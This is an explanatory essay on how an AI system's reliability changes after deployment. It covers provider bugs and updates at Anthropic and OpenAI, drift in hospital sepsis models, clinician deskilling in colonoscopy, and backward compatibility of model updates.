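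Anthropic had patched one case of this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 its engineers released what they thought was a proper solution and removed the patch. Removing it exposed a separate bug that sometimes made a fast method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The company switched to a slower, exact method and warned that this could also slightly change which tokens were chosen.

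Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A fault like the misrouting is hard to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose it raised the error rate from 2% to 10% on the answers it affected. If it affected 0.8% of answers, the overall rate would rise only to about 2.06%. Even if it affected 16%, the overall rate would be about 3.3%, still within the practice's original confidence interval.

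How much the faults affected customers also depended on where they bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect customers of these services. A model's track record on one service may therefore not apply to the same model on another.

### Three changes to Claude Code

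Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse for many users in March and April 2026. This time the causes were in the harness. On 23 April the company described three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. Its tests had suggested that the answers would be only slightly worse. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, and most users kept the new default. But many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

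On 26 March Anthropic changed how the program handled old reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can later use it as a record of why it made a particular edit. The company wanted to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

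On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool uses to 25 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. They were using the public version in many ways, while many of Anthropic's staff used a different version to test new features. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. It had passed reviews by people and software, and several kinds of automated test. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like random variation.

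Anthropic had tested the new length limits for several weeks without finding a regression in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this figure, and with enough evaluations, one will sometimes fall by chance. The company still removed the instruction immediately, which was sensible because an instruction to write less is easy to undo.

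A user who had chosen Opus 4.6 throughout would have had the same model but worse results. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes Anthropic's statement that "the models themselves didn't regress", as well as a user who could no longer trust anything Claude Code did. Others suspected that Anthropic was trying to save money. These users were right that the product had got worse, but they couldn't tell which part had changed.

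Such complaints are not always right. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 dumber, which the company denied. Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics often explain such complaints by saying that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. A wave of complaints is therefore a good reason to re-validate a system, but it doesn't by itself show that the system has got worse.

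Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the product less intelligent. After the faults of 2025, it had already promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests of the servers would not necessarily have caught changes to the harness, but the two episodes are a reason not to leave all the checking to the provider.

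### Announced changes and providers' promises

Models still change under the same name, though providers now announce more of the changes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, which it had introduced in the free version of ChatGPT three weeks earlier. Infobae reports that the new version writes shorter, less flattering answers. In OpenAI's own tests, it also made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures.

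On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average answer became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On a harder version of the test, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a test about mental health, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

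OpenAI described this update in its release notes and published the test results, but the factual error rates appeared only in a chart in an addendum to a technical report. The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Somebody who had last checked ChatGPT's facts in August would therefore tend to trust the new version too little, while somebody who had last checked in mid-October would tend to trust it too much.

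The answers also became shorter in the GPT-4 study and under Claude Code's length limits, and accuracy or quality fell in both. But shorter answers are not always worse. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to give shorter answers and be more factually reliable. A sudden change in length is easy to notice and a good reason to test the system again, but it doesn't show whether the answers have improved. The August update applied to ChatGPT but not to the API, the interface through which customers' own software uses the model, so the model behaved differently in the two under the same name.

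Unannounced changes are harder to document because they become known only if the provider later discloses them or someone outside tests the endpoint for signs of a change. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. Providers have since made several voluntary promises about versions and notice of changes.

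Anthropic promises to keep each model ID fixed, apart from minor differences caused by its serving systems, but the faults of 2025 were not minor for the people they affected. The company also says that it never deliberately reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but this does not cover accidental reductions.

OpenAI's promise to announce every update covers ChatGPT, where users can't pin a snapshot. The company's safety documents also distinguish versions that share a name. A table in the report on its August 2026 updates lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant: the original, the "May Update" and the "June Update". An adviser who wants to know which version her track record covers should note the date of each check as well as the model's name.

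A dated name protects customers only if the provider keeps serving the same model under it. Nanonets, a software vendor, quotes a developer who complained that a Google Gemini model named for a specific date was no longer that model. A complaint quoted on a vendor's blog is weak evidence, but customers who depend on a dated model still have reason to test it occasionally.

Notice periods for retiring models have become longer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. After GPT-5's release, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give people at least several months to switch models, unless keeping the old one risked catastrophic harm. OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice, so the practice has time to compare the two versions and rewrite the prompts that do worse on the new one.

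## Changes in the world and in the user's own situation

The accounting practice's assistant could become less reliable for its users even if the provider changed nothing about the model, the harness or the servers. Parliament may change the law, the practice may attract different clients, or an adviser may start asking for a different kind of help. The best evidence of this comes from hospitals, which have used predictive programs for years and usually find out later whether a patient fell ill.

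### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians describe each case by an input x, the information a system receives, and an outcome y, the right answer. For a hospital program, x might be a patient's temperature, blood tests and diagnoses, and y might be whether the patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Drift can change any of three probabilities:

- P(x) is how often each kind of input comes up. It changes when a hospital opens a cancer ward and starts admitting patients with different blood results. Researchers call this covariate shift.
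- P(y) is how often each outcome occurs. It changes when better hygiene makes sepsis rarer. This is label shift.
- P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given a particular input. It changes when bacteria become resistant to the usual antibiotic, so that a patient with the same record as one from five years ago faces a higher risk. This is concept drift, and so is a new tax rate that makes last year's answer wrong.

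These changes often happen together. For example, adding a cancer ward changes the mix of inputs, and it also makes sepsis more common if cancer patients get it more often.

A change in P(y) can matter more than people expect. Suppose a test detects 80% of the patients who have an illness (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, the test raises an alarm for 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% are ill, it raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

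The test works as well as it did before, but staff who had learned that nearly half of its alarms were right should now expect only about one in seven to be right. They also have more reason to trust it when it raises no alarm, because 0.5% of the patients it clears are ill, down from 2.4%. A track record that counted only right and wrong results would hide both changes and show a slight improvement, from 89.0% to 89.8% correct.

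The three probabilities in the example are connected. When an illness becomes rarer, a patient with a given test result is less likely to have it, so P(y|x) changes too. Researchers use the term concept drift only when the connection between the signs and the illness has itself changed.

### Sepsis models on twelve years of records

Researchers usually judge predictive programs by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of ill patients a program catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every alarm threshold. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that the AUC equals the probability that the program ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. A perfect program scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5.

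*AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used this measure to study how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. Epic Systems and Dascena, which developed sepsis programs, do not publish their models, so the researchers built their own versions from the kinds of information each company's program uses. They had the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and on all later patients.

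| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
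| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By the end, the neural network with Epic's inputs was little better than chance, mainly because the hospital had switched to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes in October 2015. The model had been trained only on the old codes, so it could no longer use a recorded diagnosis such as diabetes. The switch changed P(x), the distribution of the model's inputs, even if the patients themselves had not changed.

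The codes had never helped the network much. When the researchers mixed patients from all years and split them at random into training and test sets, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Developers often validate models this way, but here the test did not reveal the problem that came later, because the training data already included both editions of the codes.

But the codes don't explain everything. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, lost about 0.08 with or without them. Yang and colleagues also found that staff were taking fewer laboratory samples in a patient's first ten hours in intensive care. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both samples and antibiotics, so the models were partly predicting what staff would do. The average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12.

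Dascena's inputs were mainly vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the network that used them lost only 0.016. A heart rate means the same in 2019 as in 2008, so it makes sense that such a model would decline more slowly. These models were not the companies' real products, though, and a hospital could have slowed the decline by retraining them on newer records.

### A record from somewhere else

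Epic's real product also did worse than its developer had reported, but for a different reason. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three other sites. The comparison is between places rather than dates, so it is not evidence of drift. It shows that a model's performance at one hospital may not carry over to another.

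Even the comparison between places is uncertain, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes one of the researchers, who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes. He considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

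Where a model is used also seems to matter. Patel and colleagues list AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72 for the same model at nine other hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest this may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. The finding is consistent with the example above, in which alarms became less reliable as illness became rarer, because the AUC measures only how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. That does not depend on how many there are of each.

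According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to Patel and colleagues' review by saying that most of the studies in it concerned Epic's first-generation models. Epic's second sepsis model does better than its first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the new model to its own past patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, which ran in the background with its scores hidden, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

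The new model's scores also mean different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to raise an alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan would be using the same software, but if she still ignored scores in the twenties, as she had learned to do in Atlanta, she would miss patients the model had correctly flagged.

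### Some systems decline and others hold up

Few researchers have followed unchanged clinical AI systems in daily use. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four of them for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. The systems predicted sudden deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and bad outcomes after a scan. All four got worse. The AUC of the deterioration model fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months of use, while that of the outpatient model fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

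Calibration worsened earlier. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. One measure of this is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower if its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. The deterioration model's slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, while its AUC barely changed, and later to 0.71. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but a ward that sent for a doctor whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed threshold would have been acting on inaccurate risks.

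Kopanitsa found that the decline was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. Missing and late data accounted for 21% to 28% of the variation in the calibration slope, depending on which systems were in the analysis, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patient population. In the two acute-care systems, laboratory results were more often still pending and nurses' notes more often incomplete when the program made its prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs on the same day, but it may wait weeks to learn a patient's outcome. These are correlations from four anonymous systems at one organisation, and the study had a single author, so it would be worth repeating elsewhere.

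Other models have held up well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a test on patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals. A model trained only on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of a model trained on patients from 2017. One possible reason is that death, unlike sepsis, does not depend on how a hospital defines or records it. The test used old records, though, so no doctor was acting on the predictions.

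*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports that a model's performance declined modestly but remained high when a hospital ran it live. The original data included outpatients as well as inpatients, so the mix of patients may explain some of the decline.

Systems that read free text can also lose accuracy. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial in 2025 of a system that searched 884 clinical notes for side effects of treatment. It did worse than on older records. The researchers had expected this drop and attributed it to changes in the patients and in how staff write notes.

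Giving AI systems a standard shelf life would be a mistake. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. But it warns that this figure does not predict what share of pathology tools will get worse, and it treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

Outside medicine, drift can be much faster. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought.

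### When people act on the predictions

A prediction can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would develop sepsis without extra care, and that extra care halves this to 20%. The program correctly predicts 40%, nurses give the extra care, and 20% develop sepsis. Anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will wrongly conclude that the program overestimates the risk.

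If staff respond to high scores and prevent some of the harm, patients with high scores will do better than the model predicted, and its calibration slope will fall. This may account for some of the decline that Kopanitsa observed. The same could happen with a tax assistant. If it flags a deduction as risky and the adviser removes the deduction, the tax authority never objects, and the warning looks unnecessary.

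Retraining can make things worse. In *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed that when developers repeatedly replace a score that people are already acting on, the predictions may end up swinging between two values. In the example, if engineers retrain the program on the new records, the new version will predict 20%. If nurses give extra care only when the predicted risk is above 30%, they will stop giving it to these patients, 40% will fall ill, and the next version will predict 40% again.

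Liley and colleagues also found that the scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would fall ill without extra care, and nurses give more care the higher the score, so that every two percentage points of predicted risk prevent one point of actual risk. A prediction of 40% then leads to 20% of the patients falling ill. After retraining, a prediction of 20% leads to 30% falling ill, and after further rounds the predictions settle at about 27%. This is correct for patients who get the care that a score of 27% prompts, but a new nurse might take it as the risk without that care, which is still 40%.

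Once hospital staff start acting on a program's predictions, a decline in its apparent accuracy may mean that the program has got worse or that staff are using it well and preventing the outcomes it predicts. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity at first by running the program silently, so that nobody acts on its predictions.

### How a language model's knowledge ages

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and its weights don't update as the world changes. A model that learned British tax law from text written in 2022 would have been right about the 130% deduction for new machinery, but that answer became wrong when the scheme ended in March 2023.

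Suppose the assistant starts with a 2% error rate, and the right answer changes for 3% of the practice's questions each year. After two years, nearly 8% of its answers will be wrong. The errors will build up unevenly, because tax rules tend to change on fixed dates, such as the start of the tax year. They will also cluster in subjects where lawmakers have recently changed the rules, which are often the ones clients ask about.

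A model may give an outdated rule even if the rule changed before its training cutoff. If the change came only a month before, the training text may contain decades of articles about the old rule and only a few about the new one.

Many assistants can search the web or a database of statutes, which helps if they search when they need to and find the current version. But an assistant may answer from what it learned in training without searching, or it may find an outdated page. Its track record therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model.

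Pinning a snapshot protects the practice from unexpected changes to the model, but it also keeps the model's knowledge from being updated. An adviser who stays with a version because she has tested it thoroughly will get steadily worse answers on recent law. But she can prepare for this decline, since governments usually announce new tax rules before they take effect.

### New facts, bigger tasks and different aims

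The user's own life can change too. For example, a woman who often asks an assistant about painkillers, and has found its answers reliable, may become pregnant. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in later pregnancy. If she mentions the pregnancy, she is asking a kind of question on which she has never checked the assistant. If she asks the same question as last year without mentioning it, the right answer is now different. In both cases the assistant may work as well as before for nearly everyone else.

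Some assistants save facts about their users and use them in later conversations, when the facts can be out of date. Suppose a self-employed designer told his assistant that he lived in Newcastle and has since moved to Edinburgh, where Scottish income tax rates apply to his earnings. The assistant may keep calculating his tax at the English rates. He might not notice, because his question doesn't mention Newcastle and he may have forgotten that the assistant saved it.

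Ordinary testing would not reveal this mistake, because testers usually put the same questions to an assistant in new conversations, without one person's saved facts. The designer has to read what the assistant has saved about him, or state where he lives whenever it affects the answer.

People also extend trust from small tasks to larger ones. An adviser who has found 98% of the assistant's answers correct might ask it to prepare a whole tax return, which involves 30 separate judgments. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the return will be free of errors only about 55% of the time. The result could be better, because the assistant may catch some of its own mistakes, or worse, because one early mistake can make the later judgments wrong too. The adviser can't tell which from the 400 answers in the practice's record, since each was a reply to a single question.

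Large tasks are also harder to check. An adviser can compare one answer with the statute in fifteen minutes, but a complete tax return may contain a mistake in a step she never thinks to check. She would do better to treat preparing tax returns as a new use of the assistant and start a separate record for it.

Sometimes the task stays the same but the user's purpose changes. In the 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. That may be good enough if an alarm only prompts a nurse to take another look. If a hospital started giving antibiotics after every alarm, about three to seven patients without sepsis would get them for each patient with it. The alarms would be as accurate as before but no longer reliable enough for how the hospital was using them.

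A user's goals can also change. A trainee accountant might use an AI assistant to get through her work quickly, then decide that she wants to pass her professional exams. The assistant's record of correct answers does not show whether using it helps her learn.

### When the user's own skill changes

On Raz's test, whether someone should defer to a system depends partly on how well she would judge without it, and using the system may change that. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

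Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

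The patients in the later period included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower once the doctors had worked with AI.

The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop could be due to chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. Since these are rare, a study of this size could have missed quite a large change in either direction.

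In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) pointed out that other differences between the patients could explain the result. It was also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The overall detection rate of 25.7% was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

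Another reason for caution is that detection also fell in the examinations with AI. Healthcare in Europe reports that doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If the system helps doctors find more adenomas, as many trials suggest, the later patients may have had fewer to find. But the figures would look the same if the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

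A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the researchers found no lasting effect after adjusting for differences between patients.

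Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Both Zhou and Pedersen's team mention a possible mechanism, which is that doctors move their eyes less when software marks suspicious spots for them. If this habit carries over to days when the system is off, it could fade once doctors stop using the system altogether.

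The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small lasting loss, especially because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later examinations by doctors who had trained with it, but the study included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence that medical AI erodes clinicians' skills in only one study, the Polish one.

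If a user's skill does decline, she has more reason to follow the system but is less able to notice when it goes wrong. She is also less able to do the work herself when the system is unavailable. A hospital that assumes its doctors could manage without the system should occasionally measure how well they do without it.

A change in the user's skill also makes it harder to monitor a system by counting disagreements. In the earlier example, the adviser and the assistant disagreed on about 116 questions in 1,000. Suppose the figure rises to 164. The assistant's error rate may have risen from 2% to 8%, or hers may have risen from 10% to 15% because she is out of practice. To find out which, she has to look up the right answers to some of the questions on which they disagree.

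A user's skill can also improve. A trainee may be right to follow the assistant on foreign pensions in her first year, but by her third year she may handle them more accurately than it does. If she keeps deferring to it out of habit, she will introduce mistakes that she would not have made alone.

### Personal events that call for a new check

Users have to recognise for themselves when a change in their own situation, such as moving house or becoming ill, is a reason to check an AI system again, because the provider can't announce these changes as it can a new model.

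| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Moving to another country, or to a region with its own rules | The facts the assistant has saved, and a few answers that depend on where the user lives |
| A pregnancy, a new diagnosis or a new medicine | Every answer about health, with a doctor or pharmacist, before acting on it |
| Marriage, divorce, a new child or a new job | Saved facts, and answers about tax, benefits and insurance |
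| Starting work at another hospital or firm | What the system's scores and warnings mean there |
| Giving the assistant a longer task, or one with more money at stake | A few complete examples of the new task, from beginning to end |
| Acting on answers that previously served only as a starting point | Whether the old error rate is low enough for the new use |
| Months without doing the work unaided, or a course that improves the user's own skill | A few cases done alone, compared with the assistant's answers and the correct ones |

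An event matters only if it changes something the answers depend on. If the designer moves to another flat in Edinburgh, his income tax rates stay the same, but he may need to check what the assistant tells him about council tax.

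## How people adjust their reliance after an update

People who use an AI system learn where it makes mistakes. A tax adviser who knows that her assistant is weak on foreign income, for example, checks those answers against the statute and accepts the rest. After an update, the assistant may handle foreign income correctly but make new mistakes in the answers she doesn't check.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year she has learned to trust it about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If she goes on trusting it about them, she may make worse decisions than before, even though the program is more accurate overall.

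### Counting what an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, which measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive an update:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of the assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 98. The new version corrects all five old mistakes but gets two questions wrong that the old version got right, so it is right on 93 of the original 95. The score is 93/95, or 0.979. A score of 1 would mean that the update introduced no new mistakes.

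An update can reduce the number of mistakes an AI assistant makes while increasing the number its user misses. Suppose an adviser uses an assistant for her letters to clients. She checks its work on foreign income but stopped checking depreciation long ago. Before the update, the assistant made five mistakes, all about foreign income, and she caught every one. After the update, it makes two, both about depreciation, and both reach clients.

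The score would be the same if the two new mistakes were about foreign income, even though she would catch them. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible with a user if it introduces no new mistakes in the areas where that user trusts the system. An update is globally compatible if it introduces none at all, which makes it safe for every user, whatever they trust the system to do. Developers with many customers can't track what each one trusts, so they have to aim for global compatibility.

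A score means little without the new version's accuracy. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, a new version with 98% accuracy would get about 98% of any group of questions right, including the 95 the old version answered correctly. A score of 0.979 is therefore about what chance would produce, so this update did not particularly protect what users had learned.

To see how compatible ordinary updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then replacements on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They averaged the results over 500 runs.

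| Prediction | Type of model | AUC of old version | AUC of new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
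| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six models improved, but each replacement failed on at least 24% of the cases the old version got right, and the worst failed on 60%. The size of the improvement did not predict compatibility well, since the two neural networks that improved most had compatibility scores of 0.53 and 0.76. Few real updates replace a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000, so a typical update is probably less disruptive than these scores suggest.

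### What updates did to earnings in a game

Bansal and colleagues also used an online game to test how updates affect people. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label 150 box-like objects as defective or not. For each object, an AI assistant called Marvin recommended a label, and the worker could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

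Marvin was right about 80% of the objects at first. A worker who accepted every label would have earned nothing on average, because 80 correct labels in 100 would earn $3.20 and 20 wrong ones would cost $3.20. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed. Its mistakes followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. The game told workers how they had done after each object, and a worker who learned this rule could compute the blue squares, accept the rest, and earn $3.20 per 100 objects.

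Halfway through, after 75 objects, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. For one group the update was compatible. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example, so workers who still avoided all blue squares lost nothing. For a second group the update introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. For a third, Marvin's accuracy rose but the rule describing the mistakes stayed the same.

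Workers with the compatible update earned more than they would have without an update. Those with the incompatible update earned less, even though it also made Marvin more accurate. Their results fell after the update and then stabilised as they learned the new rule.

A better assistant can sharply lower a worker's pay. In the worst case, the new Marvin's 15 mistakes per 100 objects all fall among the 80 whose labels the worker has learned to accept. She then accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents instead of $3.20. She would earn more, $1, if she ignored what she had learned and accepted every label.

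Workers in the game could not use their own knowledge to spot Marvin's mistakes because the researchers set the correct labels at random, whereas a tax adviser would recognise some wrong answers. But the workers found out immediately when they had trusted Marvin wrongly. An adviser may not find out for years, so she could take much longer to recover.

Marvin's mistakes also followed unusually simple rules. Workers found the mistakes easier to learn when the rule involved fewer features and no randomness. A language model's mistakes rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue and square", so its users probably have a vaguer idea of where it fails. An update would then make less of their knowledge outdated, but they would also find the new pattern harder to learn.

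### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing how they train it. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that is higher the less probability the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, for cases that the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

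The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra weight training gives to mistakes on cases that the old version got right. At 0, training ignores the old version, and at 1, these mistakes count double. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 50% has an ordinary loss of 0.69 on that case. With λ at 1, the loss rises to 1.39 if the old version was right but stays at 0.69 if it was wrong. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding new mistakes than on correcting old ones.

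Raising λ made the replacement models more compatible in all three areas of prediction. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, but beyond a certain point each further gain in compatibility reduced it more. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers can at least choose a more compatible version without a significant loss of accuracy. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable.

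Only whoever trains the model can use this method. The accounting practice can't set λ for a model it rents, though it can calculate the compatibility score on its own questions if it has kept the old answers. The method also requires developers to know which old answers were right. Hatherley points out that there is no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, so even the score may be hard to calculate for a sepsis program.

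A training penalty for changing answers the old version got right also conflicts with the purpose of many updates. A developer who retrains a program because the patients it is used for have changed wants it to behave differently, and the penalty may limit that change. If the right answers have changed, as when a new tax rate takes effect, the developer has to remove the outdated cases before calculating the penalty. Otherwise training will preserve answers that are now wrong.

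Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary of this research, suggests that when compatibility reduces accuracy too much, developers will need good ways to explain to users how the model has changed.

### Update opacity

Hatherley doubts that such explanations will be easy to provide. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic program and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. She can't tell whether the program has got worse or has improved, in which case she should call the first patient back. A doctor who works at two hospitals may face the same problem on a single day if each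 hospital retrains its copy of the program on its own patients' data.

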